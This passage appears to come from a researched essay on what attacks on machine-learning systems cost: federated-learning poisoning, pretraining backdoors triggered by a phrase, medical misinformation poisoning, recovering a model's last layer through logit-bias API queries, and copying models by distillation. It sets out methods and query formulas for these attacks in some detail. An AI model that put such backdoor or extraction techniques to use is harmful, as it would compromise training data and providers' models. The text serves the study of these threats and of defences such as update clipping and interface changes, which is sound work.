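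| 0.01% | 10,000 | $250,000 |

For model poisoning, the attacker would also have to break into every phone, hide this from Android's security checks, and pay skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Renting a network of hijacked phones might be cheaper than buying new ones, but Shejwalkar and colleagues don't give a price. They point out that anyone who controlled so many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Someone inside the company might reach more than 10 percent of the phones, but could probably take over the server too.

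Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 percent of devices a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not measurements. They also assume that the service can stop one computer from posing as thousands of phones. If it can't, the price per phone could fall to almost nothing. They argue that a company with this problem should fix it before using federated learning.

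Banks and hospitals can also train a model together, usually with no more than 100 participants. An attacker who hacks one bank out of 50 controls 2 percent of the participants, but would need two million phones to control the same share of a hundred million. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think model poisoning is unlikely among banks, because the attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run system for much of the training.

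### What 0.01 percent of the phones can do

The team simulated services with 1,000 to 34,000 phones and tried to lower the model's overall accuracy. Without a defence, the attacks did limited damage at the shares they considered realistic. On a set of small photographs, for example, accuracy fell from 86.6 percent to 85.1 with data poisoning and to 82.9 with model poisoning. For handwritten characters, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but its results section gives about 5 and 2.

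The undefended model did well against model poisoning mainly because the server rarely picked one of the attacker's phones. If it does pick one, she can send an update so large that the model stops learning. In the test with handwritten characters, the server picked 50 phones in each of 500 rounds. If she controls 0.01 percent of the phones, each round has about a 0.5 percent chance of including one, so she waits 200 rounds on average. The team scored each attack by the best accuracy the model ever reached, so what it learned before her update arrived still counted. That is reasonable if a company keeps old versions of its model and can tell which is best.

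However, Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real services may pick up to 5,000 phones per round. At 5,000, an attacker who still controls only 0.01 percent of all phones would have at least one picked in about 39 percent of rounds, so she would typically wait only two or three rounds. She would probably ruin an undefended model before it had learned much.

A simple defence largely solves this problem. An update is a long list of numbers, so the server can measure its size with the same straight-line distance that researchers use for changes to images. The server sets a limit τ and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

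accepted update = update × min(1, τ / ‖update‖₂)

If the limit is 10 and a phone sends an update of size 1,000, the server multiplies every number in it by 0.01. The attacker can still push the model in the wrong direction, but no harder than the limit allows. With this defence, no attack using a realistic share of phones lowered accuracy by more than 1 point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the phones and wrote their updates herself. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points, and two defences that need more computation prevented any loss.

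All these attackers wanted to lower the model's accuracy across all inputs. A backdoor may need far less control, since it changes the answers to only a few inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite one experiment in which mislabelled examples implanted a backdoor despite advanced defences, and another in which a single attacker made an undefended model misclassify one chosen input every time. They did not test backdoors themselves, so a service that can stay accurate when an attacker controls 0.01 percent of its phones may still be vulnerable to a backdoor.

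### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

A large language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier work on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker would need to plant more documents to poison them.

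Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, including repeated runs, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. For most models, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

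Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

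With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data is

share = 420,000 / total number of tokens

and it halves whenever the training data double. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need for 0.1 percent.

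| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, an attacker budget of 0.1 percent would have been about 600 times too generous.

The larger models were also trained on more text, so the team trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount as well. The number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra text. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the ordinary documents contain almost nothing that contradicts the poisoned ones.

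The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, so that it would answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. According to a curve fitted to the results, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

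But the number needed can differ from 250, depending on how the model is trained. The training software adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. In one test on another model, Souly and colleagues filled whole batches of 1,024 with poisoned examples, and it took about four batches, or 4,100 examples, to make the model reliably switch from English to German. When they attacked GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

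### What the 250 documents did not show

A model that writes gibberish after a trigger phrase is a nuisance. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the phrase on a website so that models fail when they read the page, but few attackers would make money from this. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would work for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It notes that earlier researchers found it harder to create backdoors that make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training.

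After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and to stop it from answering dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive this training. They did try a simplified version of it on models that switched to German after a trigger, teaching them to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from one model and worked less than 30 percent of the time in another. The test was easy for the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct. Other research they cite has mixed results. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived later training, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

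Outsiders have noted similar limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that it doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Stealing data is more complicated than writing gibberish, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of only writing text, and tracks the backdoors through three kinds of later training. It reports both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned documents. But its largest model has 4 billion parameters, and its tests at low poisoning rates used only one training run per setting, so its results can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant in models above 13 billion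 parameters.

The number of documents needed may also differ for an attacker who has no trigger and wants to make the model worse in general, like the attackers in federated learning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage by adding gibberish or unexpected French to the training data and measuring how well the models then predict clean text. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models still wrote normally without the trigger, so 250 documents were not enough to make them worse in general.

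### Medical misinformation for under $100

False medical information doesn't need a trigger either, and it could do more harm than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical articles in a popular training dataset and trained models on it. They published the experiment in *Nature Medicine*, and AHRQ, a US health agency, summarized it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

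According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. They used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation, which increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8 percent. TechSpot reports that at the same poisoning rate, more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information.

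TechSpot also quotes the team's estimate that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is less than a quarter of a cent per article.

In both attacks, the poisoned articles average 500 tokens each and make up 0.001 percent of the data. The team therefore seems to have assumed that an attacker needs 20 times as many articles when the dataset is 20 times as large. If 2,000 articles were enough for LLaMA 2 too, writing them would cost $5. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, but false claims about vaccines compete with accurate ones, and a larger dataset probably contains more of those. The percentage may therefore matter more for misinformation than for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

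### Writing a document and getting it in

The $100 pays for writing the articles. Alber and colleagues put the articles into the training data themselves, as Souly and colleagues did with their documents. A real attacker has to publish the text where a developer will collect it and get it past the developer's filters. If each attempt has the same chance of success, her cost is roughly

cost = (n / q) × (w + s)

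where n is the number of documents she needs in the training data, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, w is the price of writing one text, and s is the price of posting it.

At a quarter of a cent each, writing 250 documents costs about 60 cents. But Graf and colleagues estimate that q is 0.13 percent for website comments, so the attacker needs about 190,000 attempts, and writing a new text for each one costs about $480. Posting them adds about $1,900 if each comment costs one cent in accounts and computing, a figure chosen only for illustration. Graf and colleagues also allow for a lower chance of success, and expect the attacker to need between 100,000 and one million pages.

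For 40,000 medical articles, the same calculation gives about 31 million attempts. Writing a separate article for each attempt would cost about $77,000 instead of $100, and posting them would cost about $308,000. She could save on writing by posting the same articles repeatedly, but developers often remove duplicates.

Even these figures may be too low, because they combine results from different experiments. Graf and colleagues studied comments on otherwise ordinary pages, but most of each document in Souly and colleagues' experiment was gibberish, which a filter could probably spot more easily. A 500-token medical article would also make a long comment, which a website's owner might delete. An attacker who bought expired web addresses could control whole pages, but those pages would still have to get past the filters.

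Anthropic makes a similar point about its own result. It thinks attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into the training data, not producing enough of it. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. That might work less well than spreading the text over many documents, since poisoned examples were less effective when many were in the same batch.

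A developer can also look for poisoning after training, though ordinary tests may not find it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. The team therefore checked the models' answers against a database of medical relationships. This caught about 92 percent of the harmful answers, and about 19 percent of the flagged answers were false alarms.

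## Recovering one layer of a commercial language model through its interface

Companies that sell access to language models publish their prices, whereas nobody publishes a price for getting a document into a training dataset. A customer's software sends text to the model through an interface, usually called an API, and the customer pays for each token sent or received. Anyone can therefore calculate the cost of an attack that consists only of queries.

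Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this kind of access to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, for $4 and $12. This is model extraction in its strictest form, because the team recovered actual parameters. On a companion web page of the same name, the researchers write that most people, themselves included, had dismissed such attacks as impractical. The paper won a best-paper award at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

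### Why the scores reveal the width

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer converts this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. The length of the hidden vector, h, is the model's width, and it is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. OpenAI's ada, for example, had a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

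The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token:

scores = W × hidden vector

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. The table shows the scores it would give for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
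| fish | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker, who sees only the scores, notices that the third column is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt will give a column that is a weighted sum of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. She concludes that the width is 2. With ada, she would need 1,024 columns before every new one was a weighted sum of those she already had.

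Real scores contain rounding errors, so the mixtures are never exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction. They estimated the model's width by counting the directions before the variation drops sharply. They tested this on six public models with known widths, and the estimate was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model hardly used the other 11 directions.

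The first two columns also contain the layer in scrambled form, as W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. More queries won't help her unscramble it, because different combinations of weights and hidden vectors can produce the same scores. Doubling every weight in the last layer and halving every hidden vector, for example, would leave the scores unchanged. She therefore gets the layer only up to a linear transformation, meaning that her version is the real one multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

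The attacker learns nothing directly about the weights in the earlier layers, which make up most of the model. In LLaMA 7B, a public model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer has about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2 percent of the total.

### Fifty thousand scores, five at a time

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias feature also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens by as much as 100 each. A customer might use this to stop the model from writing a particular word.

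The attacker can combine these two features. She sends a prompt and notes the most likely token, which she will use as a reference. She then sends the prompt again with 100 added to the scores of four other tokens. Those four and the reference are now the top five, so the interface returns log-probabilities for all of them. Within a single reply, log-probabilities differ from scores by the same amount for every token, so

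token's score − reference's score = token's log-probability − reference's log-probability − 100

If a token's log-probability is 97 above the reference's, its real score is 3 below the reference's. She repeats this four tokens at a time, and needs about 12,500 queries to get ada's complete list of scores for one prompt. If she only wants the width, she can use the same small set of tokens for every prompt, as long as the set is slightly larger than the width.

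### Paying for tokens, waiting for queries

Carlini and colleagues define two costs. The token cost is the number of tokens the attacker sends and receives, which determines her bill. The query cost is how long the attack takes, which depends on the number of queries because most providers limit how many a customer can make in a given time.

These costs can pull apart because one query can contain many tokens. In the simplest version of the attack, each query has one token in and one token out, and reveals four scores. In an improved version, the attacker sets the biases so that the model has to repeat one token m times, with the four tokens she is interested in just behind it. The text is slightly longer at each repetition, so each one counts as a new prompt and reveals four more scores. The costs per score are

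queries = 1 / 4m

tokens = (1 + m) / 4m

With ten repetitions, the attacker needs 90 percent fewer queries but only 45 percent fewer tokens. If the provider allows 3,000 queries a minute, an attack that takes 13 million queries would last about three days. The version with ten repetitions would take about seven hours and cost a little over half as much.

Some models also add hidden tokens to every query. The team counted seven for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the shortest query used nine tokens instead of two. Repetition saves more money on these models because the attacker pays for the hidden tokens less often.

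### What each model cost

The team attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

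The researchers found the width of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed the results but asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage. One sentence in the paper says the layer attack worked on all five models, but the notes to the price table say the team did not run it on the other three, to protect their weights. The paper's summary also gives a cost of "under $2,000" for gpt-3.5-turbo, which fits only the instruct version.

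Prices from the same period make it possible to check the ada figure. In Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, a different attack on the cheapest version of GPT-3 used 2 million tokens and cost 80 cents, or $0.0004 per thousand tokens. Recovering ada's layer takes about

1,024 × 50,000 / 4 = 12.8 million queries

which agrees with the table's limit of 20 million. At two tokens each, they would cost $10.24, more than twice the published $4. With many repetitions, the attacker pays for little more than one token per four scores, which brings the cost down to about $5.12. The same calculation for babbage, at $0.0005 per thousand tokens, gives $12.80, close to the published $12. The ada figure is therefore about a fifth too low for the method the team says it used. A method that reveals five scores at a time would cost $4.10, but the paper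 reports that it was less reliable in practice. Either way, the layer cost a few dollars.

The cost estimates for the gpt-3.5 models are less certain. Both are exactly ten times the cost of finding the width, whereas recovering the layer cost four times as much as finding the width for ada and six times as much for babbage. The fourfold difference in cost between the two gpt-3.5 models may come mostly from the seven extra tokens per query.

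These prices cover only the queries, not the work of 14 researchers. An attacker without OpenAI's permission would also have had to send millions of odd-looking queries without losing her account.

### One model, several prices

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they calculated the cost of mapping the complete set of scores that a model like gpt-3.5-turbo can produce, which is equivalent to recovering its last layer up to a linear transformation. They assumed a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a price of about $5 per million queries. Even with these values fixed, the cost varied by a factor of 40, depending on how the interface behaved and how the attacker did the calculation.

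| What the interface returns | Queries for one complete list of scores | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 20,000 | $410 |
| Five log-probabilities, with a calculation less sensitive to rounding | 25,000 | $512 |
| Five log-probabilities from one of four slightly different copies of the model, at random | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Only the most likely token | 800,000 | $16,384 |

OpenAI's interface gave varying answers, as in the third row. The $2,724 is about a third of Carlini and colleagues' $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, but the two teams priced queries differently. Carlini and colleagues' figures imply a price of at least $20 per million queries.

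The attacker in the last row can't see any log-probabilities, but she can raise one token's bias until the model picks that token over the reference. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two tokens' scores. The fastest simple way to find it is to halve the range of possible values with each query. Finlayson and colleagues allow eight queries per token, but narrowing a range from 100 to 0.000001 this way takes 27, which would raise the cost to about $55,000. Carlini and colleagues found a somewhat less precise method that tests many tokens at once and needs only 3.7 queries per score. At the same price per query, that would cost about $7,600, so a better algorithm can undo much of the protection that an interface change provides.

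### How OpenAI and Google changed the price

Until 2023, OpenAI's interface could return log-probabilities for the tokens in the customer's own prompt, which would have let an attacker collect scores for many prompts in one query. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it displays, and Google also changed its interface.

Carlini and colleagues write that the attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can use logit bias and see log-probabilities together. The saving in their measurements seems slightly larger, since their best attack took 0.25 queries per score with log-probabilities and 3.7 without, a ratio of about 15. Time might deter an attacker more than money. The team estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's layer would take up to 400 million queries. At 3,000 queries a minute, that would take about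 three months, and 15 times as many would take nearly four years, unless the attacker spread them over several accounts.

OpenAI also deprecated ada and babbage, and the attack costs of $4 and $12 were out of date by the time the paper appeared. Those figures were accurate for those two models, with that interface and at those token prices. A change to any of the three could make the attack cheaper, more expensive or impossible.

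Some of the work remains useful after the prices are out of date. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once an attacker has mapped a model's possible scores, getting the complete list for a new prompt takes about 800 queries instead of tens of thousands. The attacker could also publish the map so that others wouldn't have to pay for it again. It would stay accurate until the provider changed the last layer.

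Providers could also stop all the attacks described here by removing logit bias, but customers use that feature for legitimate purposes. Carlini and colleagues show that a provider can instead mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions to the last layer. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

### Decoding settings for 80 cents

Once the model has calculated the probabilities, the company's software chooses a token according to rules called decoding settings. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Other settings restrict the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, or to the smallest group whose combined probability passes a threshold.

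Naseh and colleagues showed that an outsider can work out these settings from the answers. To find the temperature, the attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times and counts how often two particular tokens appear. She also needs the model's own probabilities for those tokens, either from the interface or from the public model that the service uses. The temperature is then

temperature = ln(ratio of the model's probabilities) / ln(ratio of the observed frequencies)

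If the model assigns one token twice the probability of another, but the service produces it four times as often, the temperature is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. In tests on GPT-2, the team needed about 10,000 queries for a good estimate.

The researchers estimate that recovering all the settings would cost $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. The attack takes 400,000 queries of five tokens each for every version, so the costs differ only because OpenAI charged different prices per token. These are worst-case figures, for a service that combines several kinds of setting. The researchers tested the attack on services they had set up themselves, not on a company's product.

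To show what the settings might be worth, Naseh and colleagues imagine a company that compares nine configurations. It generates 100 paragraphs with each and pays 20 people $3.50 each per paragraph to judge them, for a total of $63,000. Stealing the settings for $40 would save nearly all of that for a competitor who would otherwise have spent the same amount, but few would need to. There are only a handful of common settings, and someone could try several and read the results in an afternoon.

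### The attack in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 fewer companies exposed the information this attack needs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. One such workaround, described in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), is again to search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token.

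Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper also estimates the cost of the next step in the attack. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. If the attacker works out the ellipsoid's exact shape, her version of the layer differs from the real one only by a rotation, rather than by an arbitrary linear transformation.

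This takes far more data. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has roughly h²/2 unknowns, so she needs that many outputs, and each output takes a number of queries proportional to h. Doubling h multiplies the cost by about eight. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002, $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and about $16.5 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model priced like gpt-4-turbo.

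She would also have to fit the ellipsoid to the data. Finlayson and colleagues timed this step for widths up to 256 and extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model, estimating that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that this estimate is rough. The largest model in their recovery experiment had a width of 64. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) adds that the computation required is large but polynomial, meaning that it rises with a fixed power of the width. Encryption relies on problems whose difficulty grows much faster.

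None of these studies recovered any layer before the last one. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that a better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because many different sets of weights in the earlier layers produce exactly the same outputs. In one toy model, Khilar could change 87.5 percent of the parameters in one earlier matrix without affecting any score. This suggests a real barrier, although the paper doesn't prove that it exists in full-sized models.

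Khilar also tested a defence in which the provider adds random noise to the scores. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but he still found the correct width at every noise level he tried. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores to hide the width without making the model's answers worse.

### Is one layer worth stealing?

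Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The layer can't generate text by itself, and an attacker who has it still can't compute gradients with respect to the prompt, because she lacks the earlier layers' weights. A competitor who wants a useful product would do better to imitate the whole model's behaviour.

The width gives only a rough idea of the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo's width at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs could only have made their measurement too high. Since most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. But some models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as babbage-002, whose width is 1,536.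 Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters could be much larger if the model uses only some of them at a time.

OpenAI still considered the gpt-3.5 widths worth keeping secret. To make the attack harder, it restricted a feature that customers used. Part of the concern may be that complete lists of scores help with other attacks. The attacker in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses them to recover a hidden prompt, such as the private instructions that a company gives its chatbot. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that nobody had asked the model about.

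Finlayson and colleagues think the method does more good than harm, because customers can use it to check on providers. If a model's scores change but still fit the old map, the provider has probably changed the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it. If the scores no longer fit, the provider has changed the last layer. A customer could also compare the map with those of public models to see whether a provider is selling someone else's model in breach of its licence, but the provider could avoid being caught by retraining the model slightly.

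## Copying a model's behaviour through its paid interface

An attacker can imitate a whole model, instead of recovering one layer, by sending it many inputs, saving the answers, and training her own model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation and use it openly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They call the original the teacher and the copy the student.

Training the student means choosing its weights φ to

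minimise the average of L(student(x, φ), teacher(x)) over all the inputs x she sent

The loss L grows as the student's answer differs more from the teacher's. The attacker computes gradients only for the student and needs only answers from the teacher.

### Equally good is not the same as identical

Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 90 right. A copy that also gets 90 right is equally accurate, but if its ten mistakes are on different reviews, the two models agree on only 80. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can even be more accurate than the original while matching it poorly.

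An attacker who wants to sell a rival review-sorting service needs the copy to be accurate, while one who wants to practise evasion on the copy needs it to agree with the original, especially where the original is wrong.

### From ten cents to a few hundred dollars

In 2016, Google and BigML let customers train a model on their own data and charge other people for its predictions. The simplest of these models worked like the toy spam filter but turned the score into a probability. Since the interface returned the probability to many decimal places, each answer gave one equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries were enough to solve for them all.

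Tramèr and colleagues copied such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, 113 queries would have cost less than six cents. The paper gives the price as under ten cents.

This shortcut doesn't work on neural networks, so the team trained copies on the original model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of test inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.96 percent. At Google's price, the first attack would have cost 56 cents and the second $5.56.

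One attack on a BigML model took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. BigML charged from 10 cents to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so the attack could have cost from about 40 cents to $20.

Three years later, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied much larger models that process text. They trained the originals themselves and used Google's prices for similar services to estimate what the queries would have cost. Their queries were Wikipedia passages, often with random words swapped in, and questions made of words picked at random from a passage.

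| Task | Queries | Estimated price | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

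Always giving the more common answer scores 62.1 percent on that task. The $5 copy captured only a third of the original model's advantage over that baseline, and the $516 copy captured about three quarters.

Agreement also depended on the inputs. The copy's answers matched the original's with a score of 86.6 out of 100 on a reading test, but only 59.2 on new questions made in the same way as the attacker's own queries. Krishna and colleagues call this "poor functional equivalence".

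The query prices leave out the large benefit of starting from BERT, a language model that Google had already released for free. Both the originals and the copies were built on it. A small network that the team trained without BERT on the same kind of queries scored 58.9 on the reading test, compared with 86.1 for the BERT copy. The small network reached 79.5 when it was trained on the test's real questions, so its size explains only part of the gap.

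Krishna and colleagues also calculated that running a 300-hour collection of recorded conversations through Google's speech recogniser would cost $430.56, and that a million translation queries of 100 characters each would cost $2,000. They trained no copy of either service, so these prices cover only the training data and don't indicate how good the resulting model would be. They warn that such prices vary widely. Many providers offer some free queries, many services cost nothing to use on a website, and the rest charge whatever suits their business.

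### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The experiments of 2016 and 2019 used models that the researchers had trained themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its language model, Claude, on a far larger scale, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave larger figures and covered more companies. All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's claims.

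| Accused company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
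| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, compared with 1.6 million a day for the September figure. Either the traffic rose sharply after 5 June or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

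Exchanges also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. Anthropic says that most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to tidy up answers Zhipu had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's replies to customers as its own model's and kept at least some of them for training.

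OpenAI made a similar accusation on 12 February, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the memo, as quoted by The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. Google has also published a report on distillation attempts. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that accuse Chinese firms of distillation.

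### Replies and outside evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published its article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. He is right that the technique is common. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

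Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It describes these records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check the counts. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and has asked Congress to penalise the laboratories it accuses.

The best outside support comes from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, whose *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. But Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may be relying partly on Anthropic's records.

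Their advisory also contains an error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the first R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong.

Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several companies and the US government report it, but the exact numbers are based mostly on Anthropic's own account.

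### Pricing 151 million exchanges

Anthropic has not said what the exchanges cost, or how many tokens they contained. The Alibaba figure is the easiest to price because Anthropic says the campaign targeted two particular models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In February 2026, the list price of Opus 4.6 was $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received. If every exchange cost that much,

cost = exchanges × (tokens sent × $5 + tokens received × $25) / 1,000,000

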